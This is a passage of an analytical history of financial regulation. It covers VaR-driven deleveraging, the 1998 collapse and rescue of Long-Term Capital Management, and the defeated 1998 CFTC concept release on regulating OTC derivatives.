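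British regulators had already acted as though rules could force sales. Life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. This test was not a VaR rule, but it posed the same danger of forced selling. The authorities suspended it for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and relaxed it in the summer of 2002 to prevent such selling.

### What happened to leverage

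*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) provides the strongest later evidence. It covers the five large US investment banks and the three commercial banks with the largest trading operations. If a firm keeps its VaR equal to its owners' capital, its leverage is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets. A firm with $4 of capital and a VaR of 4 cents per dollar can hold $100 of assets. If its VaR rises to 5 cents, it can hold only $80.

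The firms roughly followed this rule in the crisis. VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its normal standard deviation, but the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed because the firms cut leverage, which fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The rule predicts that leverage halves when VaR per dollar doubles, but Adrian and Shin's estimates for the investment banks over the whole sample imply a fall of about a quarter.

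This supports the claim that financial firms shed risk together when measured risk rises, which Jorion had doubted. It does not show that the VaR figures caused the selling. Because VaR relied on past data, VaR per dollar peaked only in June 2009, after most of the fall in leverage and six months after the volatility implied by option prices had peaked. Adrian and Shin's explanation is that lenders limit how much a firm can borrow so that its chance of failure stays constant. Firms would then follow something like a VaR rule even if regulators did not use VaR. Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements, made a similar point in 2003, calling procyclical behaviour endemic to financial systems.

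In the model from *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, VaR rules generally amplify shocks, but under certain circumstances they soften the effect of changing default rates on banks.

The two sides are now closer on capital charges than they were in 2002. Jorion wanted charges that move slowly, while Danielsson and colleagues want banks to build up extra capital in booms that they can use in a slump. Danielsson and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because firms would still use VaR to set traders' limits and lenders would still demand more collateral when prices fell. Nobody has yet separated the effect of VaR limits from that of nervous lenders, who would have cut off credit in 2008 with or without a model.

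## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998: the lessons drawn and those left aside

A hedge fund is a private investment fund, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people. In 1998 no US regulator limited how much a hedge fund could borrow. Only the partners' judgement, which relied partly on a VaR model, and the lenders' caution limited borrowing at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund. That year the fund lost about nine-tenths of its capital, and a group of banks and securities firms took it over to prevent a default.

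The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), which the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC signed as members of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. John Meriwether, a famous bond trader from Salomon Brothers, started the fund in 1994. His partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, as well as Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Investors earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors, cutting the fund's capital to $4.8 billion, but kept its positions about as large as before.

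### A convergence trade

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one and waited for the prices to converge. *Arbitrage*, a chapter by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in a 2006 book, draws on interviews with LTCM's partners and their rivals. It describes a $5 billion trade of this kind involving the swap spread, which is the fixed interest rate on a swap minus the yield on a government bond of similar length.

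LTCM held government bonds and paid the fixed rate on swaps, so it would gain if the spread widened. If interest rates in general rose, the bonds lost value and the swaps gained about as much. That left LTCM exposed mainly to changes in the spread, which are small. On a ten-year contract, a change of a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 0.7% of the notional amount.

The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, which is 0.7% of $5 billion. An investor who had put up the whole $5 billion would have earned more in a savings account. LTCM put up only $100 million to $125 million, so its return was 28% to 35%. About $50 million of its money covered the part of the price it could not borrow, and the rest was a reserve against losses.

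Borrowing magnified losses just as much. LTCM had bet that swap spreads would narrow in the United States and Britain. From June–July to September 1998, the average spread widened from 0.41 to 0.64 percentage points in the United States and from 0.52 to 0.92 in Britain. On a ten-year, $5 billion position, these increases would cost about $80 million and $140 million respectively. The larger loss exceeds all the capital behind the trade. LTCM could expect to recover its money if it held such a position to the end, but to do that it had to meet every demand for collateral.

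### A nine-sigma month

At the end of August 1998 the fund had over $125 billion of assets. It had lost $1.8 billion that month, 44% of its capital at the end of July, and had only $2.3 billion left, so its leverage was above 50. Measured against the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January, its leverage would have been more than 25.

*Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) compared LTCM's losses with the risk the fund had told investors to expect. LTCM had estimated a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month, consistent with the square-root-of-time rule. These figures imply a 99% VaR of $105 million a day and $480 million a month.

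August's loss was almost nine times the model's monthly standard deviation. A loss that large would not be expected even once in the age of the universe on a normal curve, and only about once in 700 years on a Student-t curve with four degrees of freedom. So a curve with fatter tails would not have fixed the model. Either its standard deviation was far too low, or the markets of August 1998 no longer behaved like those its data came from.

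### What the model missed

Jorion blamed LTCM's underestimate of its risk on short history and concentrated risk. The partners knew that their data might mislead them, and they adjusted for it. According to MacKenzie, the US swap spread had a historical standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points a year, and they used 0.15. Five years of data showed correlations between their trades of 0.1 or less, and they tested the portfolio with 0.3. Their model then predicted annual volatility of 14.5% in the fund's value, but the actual figure was 11%, so a backtest before 1998 would have made the model look cautious.

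During the crisis the correlations rose to about 0.7. The fund had thirteen major positions. If they were equal in size and risk, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the portfolio's sigma by 43%. That correction would reduce a nine-sigma loss only to a six-sigma one, so the individual trades must also have moved much further than their sigmas implied.

The Working Group noted that LTCM had spread its money across the world's markets but not across strategies. In nearly every market, it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. When Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August, investors everywhere wanted safe assets, and the extra return grew instead.

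LTCM's use of its data made the errors worse. In Jorion's account, the fund used one covariance matrix, a table of sigmas and correlations, both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a trader buys $1 billion of one bond and sells $1 billion of a similar one, each with a sigma of $10 million. The pair has a sigma of $2 million if the correlation is 0.98, but $4 million if it is 0.92. As in Ju and Pearson's analysis, a trader who searches hundreds of pairs for the lowest measured risk will tend to pick those whose correlation is overstated in the data, so the VaR comes out too low. Jorion added that the method favours trades that look like safe profits on recent evidence but, like selling options, lose heavily in rare events.

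The size of LTCM's positions made them hard to sell. In a few futures markets it held well over 10% of all open contracts. A one-day VaR assumes that a firm can exit its positions quickly, and in September LTCM could not. Its difficulties also became public on 2 September, when Meriwether wrote to investors about the August loss and the letter reached the internet within minutes. LTCM was known to own hurricane bonds, which pay less if a storm causes large insurance claims. Their price fell 20% that day, although no hurricane had become more likely.

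LTCM had also sold five-year options on share indices, and it had to post more collateral whenever their market value rose. Few people were trading these options in September, so the banks holding them had some freedom in valuing them. A high value suited the banks because they would keep the collateral if LTCM failed. MacKenzie reports that these valuations cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. No statistical model of past prices includes the chance that trading partners will mark up a firm's debts because they expect it to fail.

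MacKenzie thinks the larger cause was imitation. Other banks and funds had copied LTCM's trades, and when they were forced to sell, prices moved further against it. To separate this effect from the general rush to safety, he compared markets where LTCM held different positions. The volatility implied by five-year option prices rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the five share indices where LTCM had sold options, and by less than 5 points in Japan, where it had not. Swap spreads rose by only 0.06 percentage points in France, where LTCM had bet on a rise. The price data came from the successor fund Meriwether founded, and many of the interviews were with former partners, who had an interest in blaming imitators. But the pattern is hard to explain by a rush to safety alone.

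MacKenzie also rejects the popular story that the partners had blind faith in their models. They stress-tested the portfolio against a stock market crash, a default by Italy, a Chinese devaluation and the collapse of Europe's planned single currency, and bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default. They also knew that investors might rush to safety. They assumed that other traders would step in to profit once spreads became wide enough, but in August 1998 those traders were selling too.

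MacKenzie argues that leverage explains LTCM's collapse only in the way that altitude explains a plane crash. This comparison gives too little weight to the fund's $2.7 billion payout in December 1997. If the partners had kept that money and made the same trades, the same losses would have left the fund with about $3 billion. It might well have lost less, since fewer people would have expected it to fail. The Risk.net article *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes* reports that Scholes later accepted that the fund's risk and leverage had been unsustainable.

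### Was it a failure of risk management?

In *Risk Management Failures* (2008), the finance professor René Stulz argues that a large loss does not prove that anyone managed risk badly. Suppose the partners in January 1998 could choose trades with a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 24.05%, which most investors would gladly accept. If the 1% outcome then occurs, the newspapers will call it a failure of risk management, although the partners knew the odds and accepted them. Stulz holds that risk managers must measure and report risks correctly, and that the firm's leaders decide which risks to take.

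If the true chance of the 70% loss was instead 25%, the expected return would have been 1.25%, less than the fund could have earned on Treasury bills, and the risk managers would have made a terrible mistake. Stulz concludes that we cannot tell from the loss which case was true, because the fund would have lost 70% in either one.

He is right that the loss does not prove the risk was high, but it is evidence. Four good years followed by a disaster are about eight times as likely with a 25% annual chance of disaster as with a 1% chance. Someone who thought the two equally plausible in 1994 should have been fairly sure by the end of 1998 that the risk was high.

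Stulz's proper test is to ask what information the fund had and how it used it. LTCM does poorly on that test. It had told investors to expect a loss above 20% in only one year in 50, and had claimed that its risk was similar to that of owning the S&P 500 without borrowing. Jorion's criticism of the covariance matrix concerns the method, and would hold even if the fund had never lost money. On Stulz's terms, the payout was a decision about how much risk to take, though a faulty estimate of risk made it look safer than it was. The partners used it to raise leverage because they did not want to settle for returns of 17%, and they had almost $2 billion of their own money in the fund.

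Stulz's example counts only the gains and losses of the fund's own investors. In September 1998 officials were worried about everyone else.

### The lenders

LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that losses of this size would not have bankrupted the fund's main creditors. The Federal Reserve feared that the creditors would all sell at once, in markets that were already close to seizing up. On 23 September, at a meeting arranged by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve put in no money. Four months earlier, the CFTC had asked whether the private derivatives market, which supplied much of LTCM's leverage, needed closer oversight.

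The GAO concluded that LTCM grew so large mainly because its lenders failed to enforce their own written standards for dealing with hedge funds. The fund gave them balance sheets and income statements, which revealed little about its risks. Regulators said the lenders accepted this because they were impressed by the partners' reputations, were competing for profitable business, and had become less careful after several good years.

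They also relied too much on collateral. Suppose a bank has a swap with the fund that is worth $10 million to the bank, and it holds $10 million of Treasury bonds as security. The fund defaults, and by the time the bank replaces the swap, its price has risen to $14 million. The bank loses $4 million on a debt it thought was fully secured. To protect itself, the bank would have had to demand extra collateral at the start to cover what regulators call potential future exposure. LTCM negotiated contracts that required no extra collateral.

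Regulators, in turn, relied on the lenders. In late 1997 and early 1998 the Federal Reserve surveyed several large banks about hedge funds and found their procedures adequate, but its examiners did not check whether the banks followed them. Examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures, and LTCM was not among the largest at any of these banks. Days before officials visited the fund in September 1998, Greenspan told a House committee that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money." Each lender saw only its own dealings with LTCM, and nobody calculated the total across lenders.

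### What officials recommended, and what happened

In January 1999 the Basel Committee's *Banks' interactions with highly leveraged institutions* announced guidance that banks lending to funds like LTCM should investigate these borrowers properly, measure potential losses on derivatives more accurately, and set and monitor overall credit limits. The Committee considered regulating the funds directly, but said this would need a much wider review and the cooperation of other regulators.

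In April the Working Group went further, naming excessive leverage as the main problem and saying it was not confined to hedge funds. LTCM's leverage had been 28 to 1 at the end of 1997. A year later the five largest US investment banks averaged 27 to 1, and the five largest commercial banking groups nearly 14 to 1.

The Working Group decided against a uniform limit on leverage because such a limit, like any crude capital ratio, might push managers into riskier assets or into derivatives that do not appear on the balance sheet. VaR divided by capital would be a more meaningful measure, but it depends on the quality of the model. The Working Group preferred to make lenders more careful.

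In October the GAO said this was not enough. The securities firms that had helped LTCM borrow did much of that business through affiliates that neither the SEC nor the CFTC regulated. The Working Group wanted Congress to let the agencies collect information from these affiliates and inspect them. The GAO suggested that Congress also consider letting the agencies set capital standards for the affiliates and take enforcement action.

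By mid-2007, just before the crisis, the recommendations had fared as follows.

| Recommendation in 1999 | Position by mid-2007 |
|---|---|
| Large hedge funds should publish regular financial reports (Working Group) | Congress passed no such law. The SEC required many fund managers to register, which is a weaker measure, but a court struck down the rule in June 2006. |
| Public companies should disclose large exposures to highly leveraged firms (Working Group) | The SEC does not appear to have adopted such a rule. |
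| Lenders should improve their own controls (Working Group, Basel Committee) | Twelve large firms published standards in 1999, and a successor group revised them in 2005. Compliance was voluntary. |
| Regulators should press banks to manage risk better (Working Group, Basel Committee) | US bank regulators issued new guidance in early 1999 and told examiners what to look for. |
| Capital rules should follow risk more closely (Working Group) | The Basel Committee agreed Basel II in 2004. The SEC let large investment banks use models from the same year. |
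| The SEC and CFTC should have more power over unregulated affiliates (Working Group, GAO) | Congress did not grant it. Five investment banks accepted SEC supervision of their parent companies voluntarily. |
| The law should protect netting when a trading partner fails (Working Group) | Congress strengthened it in the bankruptcy law of 2005. |
| Offshore financial centres should face stronger incentives to meet international standards (Working Group) | The International Monetary Fund began assessing these centres in 2000. |
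| Regulators should coordinate across industries (GAO) | The agencies went on consulting each other, but had no new duty to do so. |

Congress and the regulators acted most fully on netting and risk-sensitive capital, both of which the industry also wanted. Netting lets a firm cancel all its contracts with a failed partner and settle the difference. A bank that owes a fund $90 million on some swaps and is owed $100 million on others has only $10 million at stake. The Working Group admitted that when many firms do this at once, their rush to replace the contracts can move prices further, but it thought it would be worse to leave firms unsure whether their contracts would be honoured.

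The Working Group's request for risk-sensitive capital looks odd in a report about a fund whose model had failed, but it came with conditions. The group wanted rigorous backtesting and meaningful stress tests, and said it did not intend to reduce securities firms' capital. It also warned against relying on models "built only on very recent price data." Basel II kept the backtests and required stress tests, but still relied on VaR and on banks' own estimates.

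The Working Group set out three stronger measures to consider if lenders failed to restrain leverage: supervision and capital standards for whole securities groups, direct regulation of hedge funds, and direct regulation of derivatives dealers outside the existing rules. By 2007 only the supervision of securities groups was in place, through the SEC's voluntary programme.

The reluctance to regulate hedge funds had a practical basis, since LTCM's fund was legally a Cayman Islands partnership and other funds could have moved abroad too. Lenders also became more careful for a time. A survey that the GAO cites found that every large firm questioned had less exposure to hedge funds in mid-1999 than before the crisis. When another hedge fund, Amaranth, lost about $6 billion on natural gas in September 2006, officials did not have to organise a rescue.

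The Working Group had itself described the plan's weakness. A lender has reason to protect its own capital, but none to limit its risks "to reduce the danger of contagion for other firms." Better discipline among lenders could therefore make each one safer without anyone watching the total risk. Such discipline also offered little protection against the lenders' own leverage, which in several cases was about as high as LTCM's.

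The discipline did not last either. By April 1999 banks had begun easing their terms for hedge funds again. In January 2000 the Basel Committee (2000) reported "varying degrees of progress" and asked for more work on potential future exposure, collateral and stress testing. In February 2007 the Working Group, with new members, issued principles for private investment funds that again relied mainly on market discipline. The Basel Committee (2024) did not replace its 1999 guidance until December 2024, when it said the new version addressed "long-standing industry weaknesses" in how banks manage the risk that a trading partner will fail.

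## The CFTC's 1998 proposal on derivatives and how it was defeated

The CFTC's concept release of 7 May 1998 contained 75 numbered questions about OTC derivatives but no proposed rule. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day. In October Congress stopped the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps until the following spring, and in December 2000 it removed most of the market from the agency's jurisdiction. Much of the argument concerned whether a swap is legally a kind of futures contract.

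### Swaps and the law on futures

The Commodity Exchange Act requires futures to trade on exchanges that the CFTC supervises. Unless Congress or the CFTC has exempted it, a privately agreed future is illegal and a court may refuse to enforce it. The act and its 1922 predecessor at first dealt with grain. In 1974 Congress widened the definition of a commodity to cover nearly anything on which people trade futures, except onions. At the Treasury's request, it left out private trading in foreign currency and government bonds. It made no provision for swaps, which barely existed then.

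A swap can do the same job as a future. Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, gives the example of a company with a floating-rate loan that fears a rise in interest rates. It can fix its borrowing cost by selling interest-rate futures on an exchange or by agreeing a swap with a bank and paying a fixed rate. The main differences are that the swap can match the loan's exact size and dates, and that with the swap the company loses its protection if the bank fails.

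In 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate individually tailored swaps as futures. A year later a federal court found that some privately traded contracts on North Sea oil were futures, which alarmed dealers. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the CFTC exempt contracts "either unconditionally or on stated terms or conditions", but did not decide whether swaps were futures.

In January 1993, the CFTC used the new power to exempt swaps between financial institutions, governments, and companies or individuals above a certain size, such as $10 million in assets. To qualify, a swap could not have standardised terms, trade on an exchange-like system, or go through a clearing house, and each party had to take the other's creditworthiness into account. The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. In a study for Congress the same year, it concluded that the market needed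 no fundamental change in regulation.

In 1994, Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greeting Cards lost money on derivatives and accused their dealer, Bankers Trust, of misleading them. A Bankers Trust affiliate had given Gibson valuations that understated Gibson's losses, and in December the CFTC ordered it to stop such conduct. Earlier that year, the GAO had recommended federal safety regulation for all major derivatives dealers, including affiliates of securities firms and insurers that no federal agency supervised. Congress did not act on the recommendation.

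In a July 1994 reply to the GAO, the President's Working Group wrote that the CFTC could use its authority to "reevaluate and impose conditions on exemptions" if the market needed more constraints. Four years later, three of the group's four members, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, denied that the CFTC had this authority.

In 1997 the GAO counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. Of these, 209 involved complaints about dealers' sales practices, with losses estimated at $3.2 billion. The GAO recommended a comprehensive review of those practices. In March 1998 Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin declined on behalf of the Working Group, explaining that the group had no independent budget and that each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role." CFTC chair Brooksley Born was already preparing to review the agency's rules.

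### What the CFTC asked

The CFTC argued for a review on the grounds that the market had outgrown the 1993 exemption. In mid-1997 members of the dealers' association held interest rate swaps, currency swaps and interest rate options with an outstanding notional amount of $28.7 trillion, up from about $11 trillion at the end of 1994. The CFTC put the market value of these contracts at over $860 billion, using a GAO estimate that market value was about 3% of the notional amount. Some swaps had become nearly standard products, and several organisations wanted to clear them.

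| Subject | Number of questions | One thing the CFTC wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which swaps the exemption should cover | 16 | Should it include standardised swaps? |
| Hybrids (securities or deposits with a built-in derivative) | 12 | Does the test for exempting them need changing? |
| Who may take part | 4 | Do some participants need more protection? |
| Clearing | 8 | What should a clearing house for swaps have to do? |
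| Trading systems | 3 | What conditions should apply to them? |
| Registration of dealers | 4 | Would a simple notice be enough? |
| Dealers' capital | 3 | Do credit ratings already reassure customers? |
| Dealers' internal controls | 5 | Could good controls replace capital requirements? |
| Sales practices | 13 | Should dealers regularly tell customers what their positions are worth? |
| Records and reports | 2 | Who should keep or file them? |
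| Self-regulation | 5 | Could industry bodies make government rules unnecessary? |

Several of these changes would have loosened the rules. For example, the 1993 exemption did not cover standardised or cleared swaps, so extending it to them would have given dealers more freedom. The CFTC even said that capital requirements "may be unnecessary", because the parties were sophisticated and other agencies already set standards for many of them. It also said that internal controls mattered more when firms calculated capital with VaR models, and that good controls included backtesting, stress tests and a risk unit independent of the traders.

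Since 1995 a group of large securities firms had voluntarily sent the CFTC quarterly reports listing each firm's 20 largest derivatives exposures. The reports didn't name the other party, so the CFTC could not have told if the same hedge fund appeared on every list. Yet only one of the 75 questions asked whether to require reports, while 13 concerned sales practices. The CFTC was mainly concerned with how dealers treated their customers, and asked much less about what would happen to the financial system if a large dealer failed.

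The commissioners approved the release by three votes to one. The dissenter, Barbara Holum, agreed the exemptions deserved a review but thought some of the questions concerned types of regulation unsuited to a private market. The CFTC promised that the exemptions would stay in force meanwhile, that any new restriction would follow another round of comment and apply only to later contracts, and that it would defer to other agencies that already had adequate rules. Comments were due by 13 July, but *Over-the-counter derivatives; concept release* (1998) extended the deadline to 11 September at the request of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and two industry associations.

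### From the April meeting to the July hearings

The other regulators had tried to stop the release before it came out. The Working Group discussed it in April 1998, and handwritten notes of the meeting survive in the Clinton presidential library. Nobody knows who took them or how closely they follow the speakers' words. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the notes in detail.

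According to the notes, Rubin warned that the "financial community" was "petrified" and that the plan would create "uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions". He said that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Born thought Rubin was asking the CFTC not to uphold the law. Rubin replied that he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing but saw a "better way to proceed". Lawrence Summers, his deputy, agreed. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, called it "problematic" to raise the subject publicly without the other agencies' support. Greenspan feared that the market would move to London.

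The best-known story about the dispute is second-hand. Michael Greenberger, who ran the CFTC's trading and markets division, recalled after the 2008 crisis that he walked into Born's office as she was finishing a phone call with Summers. He said Born told him that Summers had 13 bankers in his office who predicted the CFTC would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. The story fits the April notes, in which Summers says that regulators and the industry saw the CFTC's position "as being disastrous for markets", but the notes do not confirm that the call took place.

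Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) carried out the threat on the day of the release. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, they expressed "grave concerns", seriously questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction, and offered to pursue legislation. On 5 June they sent Congress a draft bill that would bar the CFTC from issuing or proposing new rules on swaps and hybrids until Congress renewed the agency's funding authority for a year after 2000. The bill would also give temporary legal protection to swaps linked to shares and corporate bonds, and require the Working Group to study the market and report within a year.

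Some White House staff were unconvinced by the Treasury's case. Sarah Rosen, an adviser on the National Economic Council, wrote that "without better justification", the Treasury's draft testimony sounded as if the department wanted to protect traders from regulation. She also objected to the claim that merely asking questions did harm: "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

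In July the House Banking Committee considered a stronger bill, H.R. 4062. Born (1998), in the House version of *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, explained that the CFTC would need the Treasury secretary's permission even to propose a rule or enforcement action on swaps. She expected the Treasury to refuse every time, because it held that the CFTC had no authority over swaps. The bill would also create an eight-member body to review derivatives rules. Six members would come from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, whose officials had told a House subcommittee on 10 June that the CFTC's powers over this market should pass to them.

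On 24 July, the day of that hearing, the CFTC promised not to propose or issue new rules on swaps or hybrids before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. Eight trade associations welcomed this as a constructive step, but the other regulators still wanted a law. At a Senate hearing on 30 July, Summers said the CFTC had repeated in its letter its old position that it was not appropriate to regulate swaps as futures, while Levitt complained that it had not.

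### Could a losing party walk away?

The opponents' main argument was about legal certainty. Summers explained in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony* that the CFTC could exempt most swaps even if they turned out to be futures, but not swaps linked to individual company shares or bonds. A 1982 agreement between the SEC and the CFTC, which Congress wrote into law, banned futures on these securities, and the CFTC had no power to lift the ban. If a court decided such a swap was a future, the contract would be void.

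Suppose a bank agrees to pay a fund the year's return on $10 million of a company's shares in exchange for interest, and buys the shares to hedge. If the shares fall by 40%, the fund owes the bank $4 million, which covers the bank's loss on them. But if the fund can persuade a court that the swap was an illegal future, the bank bears the whole loss. The fund's case would be stronger the more closely swaps resembled futures, and the CFTC was now asking how close the resemblance was.

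Born answered that the release did not change the legal status of any contract. The exemptions remained in force, and swaps that did not meet their terms were at legal risk whether or not the CFTC asked about them. Her staff had watched the market for signs of disruption and found none. At the House Banking Committee's hearing, officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve could not cite any either.

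Summers was right about the defect in the law. The North Sea oil ruling showed that a court could find private contracts to be futures, and in February 1998 the CFTC had unsettled dealers in share and credit swaps by claiming exclusive authority over some of the products in an SEC proposal. At the end of that year, contracts linked to shares had a notional amount of $1.6 trillion, about 2% of the OTC market. But the defect was older than the CFTC's release, and Congress could repair it without restricting the agency. The Working Group later proposed that a party should not be able to escape a contract solely because it, or the other side, had failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Only the second part of the June bill dealt with this problem directly.

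Opponents replied that any new CFTC rule for swaps would have to treat some of them as futures, and that traders would anticipate this. This is a reasonable objection to a rule but a weaker one to a request for comment, especially since the Treasury, by publicly questioning the CFTC's jurisdiction, had itself told every party losing money on a swap that the law was in doubt.

### Did professionals need protecting?

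Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, told the House committee that professional parties had managed their risks well by checking each other's credit, setting limits, taking collateral and insisting that dealers be rated A or higher. He said a dealer caught cheating faced lawsuits and, worse for business, the loss of its reputation. He saw no need to regulate private contracts between professionals beyond the ordinary supervision of banks and securities firms.

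The evidence on fraud was mixed. Born pointed to the GAO's figures and to Merrill Lynch's agreement to pay Orange County $400 million over its derivatives sales. The exemption also covered pension funds and local governments, which were not always experts. About half of the users the GAO surveyed believed that their dealer owed them a special duty of care in at least some transactions, while dealers' associations said that dealers owed no such duty. But the $3.2 billion in disputed losses was less than 0.4% of the market value the CFTC had estimated. Procter & Gamble had been able to sue, and the CFTC had acted on the Gibson case under the powers it already had. On customer protection alone, opponents could fairly say that the existing remedies worked.

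The weakness in Greenspan's argument was that a bank manages its risks to protect itself. The Working Group would write of hedge funds the following April that a lender has no reason to limit its risks for the sake of other firms. Greenspan himself said on television on 7 May, the day of the joint statement, that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested", and that this would eventually happen. In July he told the committee, "I have no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom at the next significant downturn". He still saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability. Born quoted both remarks to the Senate, but she spent more of her testimony on fraud and legal authority than on what such losses would do to other firms.

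### Whose market was it?

Levitt (1998), in *Regarding the Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*, made the fullest case against the CFTC's jurisdiction. He argued that ordinary swaps were not futures and that Congress had never said it intended the CFTC to regulate private markets. Congress had given the agency a power to exempt, he said, and the CFTC was now proposing so many conditions on its exemptions that they would amount to a new system of regulation.

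Born replied that the act covered futures and commodity options wherever people traded them. Congress had expressly allowed exemptions with conditions, and had written in its 1992 conference report that the CFTC should be able to "respond to future developments". She also presented the Working Group's letter of July 1994. Together, that letter and the joint statement suggest that the three agencies had no settled view of the law.

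The opponents had reason to doubt whether a particular swap was a future, since Congress had deliberately left the question open. But Born had much the better argument on whether the CFTC could review conditions it had written five years earlier. Summers went furthest, telling the Senate that there was no consensus that the CFTC had authority to regulate the market "or raise questions about possible regulation". But an agency hardly needs settled jurisdiction over every contract in a market to ask the public how that market works.

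The Federal Reserve and the Treasury also argued that the act served no purpose here because it was meant to stop manipulation and protect small investors. Greenspan said that nobody could corner a market in dollars as speculators had cornered wheat. Born answered that Congress had long ago extended the act beyond farm products. Financial contracts made up nearly 75% of exchange-traded futures and options, and the act also guarded against fraud and the failure of firms that handled customers' money.

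Greenspan was right about corners, but there are other ways to manipulate a price. His example of a rate too broadly based to corner was LIBOR, a published average of large banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. LIBOR set the payments in many swaps. In 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays for submitting false estimates, partly to benefit its own derivatives positions, though nobody had shown such manipulation in 1998.

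### Would the business go to London?

Summers argued that small differences in regulation can decide where a market settles for decades. He gave the example of the market in dollar deposits held outside the United States, which grew up in London in the 1960s. Dealers had told the Treasury that business was already starting to move. He said that dealers were reportedly pulling back from customised products for agricultural companies, that large corporations were delaying derivatives on their own shares, and that a software company was said to have chosen Britain over the United States. The OCC (1998), which supervises national banks, gave the House committee a similar warning.

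Summers himself called this evidence anecdotal, and all of it came from people with an interest in the outcome. Born had no better evidence that business was staying. The worldwide OTC market grew by 11% in the second half of 1998, to $80 trillion in notional amounts, but that total doesn't show whether trading left New York.

Greenspan gave the best evidence of a foreign advantage, and it concerned the law the CFTC was proposing to review. The London Clearing House planned to begin clearing interest rate swaps in 1999, and an electronic service for one kind of interest rate contract might not open in the United States because of the Commodity Exchange Act. The 1993 exemption did not allow clearing or exchange-like trading. The CFTC had asked eleven questions about whether and how to allow them, and a freeze on its rules could easily have delayed the answers. Born told the Senate that the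 Treasury's bill might stop the CFTC from approving the London Clearing House's application.

### The rescue and the moratorium

By September 1998, LTCM, which had drawn much of its leverage from OTC derivatives, had become a test case for Born's argument about fragility. A week after the fund's rescue, the Treasury Department (1998) still wrote to the chairman of the House Banking Committee urging Congress to pass the standstill bill, arguing that it would lower the risk to the financial system by reducing legal uncertainty.

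The letter helps explain why the rescue made so little difference. The lawmakers negotiating the farm spending bill had already provisionally agreed to include a version of the standstill, so its supporters only had to keep the clause in place, not win a new vote on derivatives. The Treasury also pointed out that the CFTC could still act in a market emergency, which answered one of Born's objections from July. The bill *HR 4507* would likewise have let the CFTC rule on requests for exemptions during the standstill.

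Officials also saw the fund's failure as a problem of borrowing and careless lenders, which called for better credit checks and gave no particular reason to change the law on swaps. The Treasury wrote to ask the Working Group's staff to study hedge funds. On the same day, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked for a study of OTC derivatives. Senator Richard Lugar, who had signed that request, later told a U.S. Senate hearing that it followed the Russian default, LTCM's near-collapse and the CFTC's "overtures" towards regulating the market alone, grouping the concept release with the two financial shocks. In 1998 both chairmen wanted the release to be dealt with by the Working Group, where Born was one of four members.

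The rescue of LTCM did not convince Born's opponents that they had been wrong. Private firms had paid for it, and the banking system had survived. Believers in market discipline could blame the lenders for failing to apply it and expect them to do better next time. Officials who accepted that the rules were inadequate would also have had to explain their record over the previous five years. When the Working Group was drafting its report on LTCM, Douglas Elmendorf of the White House Council of Economic Advisers recommended saying that financial innovation had made the rules outdated. He was not sure how much this explained, but he called it "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

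The standstill became law as part of an omnibus spending bill. President Clinton had vetoed the farm spending bill because he wanted higher price guarantees for certain crops, and Congress folded farm spending into the much larger omnibus bill. He signed it on 21 October 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1999*. The bill contained $61.8 billion for agriculture alone, and a member who disliked the clause on swaps would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it.

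The law restricted the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps and hybrids until 30 March 1999 and froze the legal status of existing contracts. It did not restrict other regulators, and on 3 November Levitt's SEC published a voluntary scheme of lighter rules for derivatives dealers that it had already been preparing. Firms that joined could use VaR models to calculate the capital they had to hold against market risk. Levitt had described the scheme to senators as a kind of laboratory for testing VaR before the SEC extended it to all securities firms.

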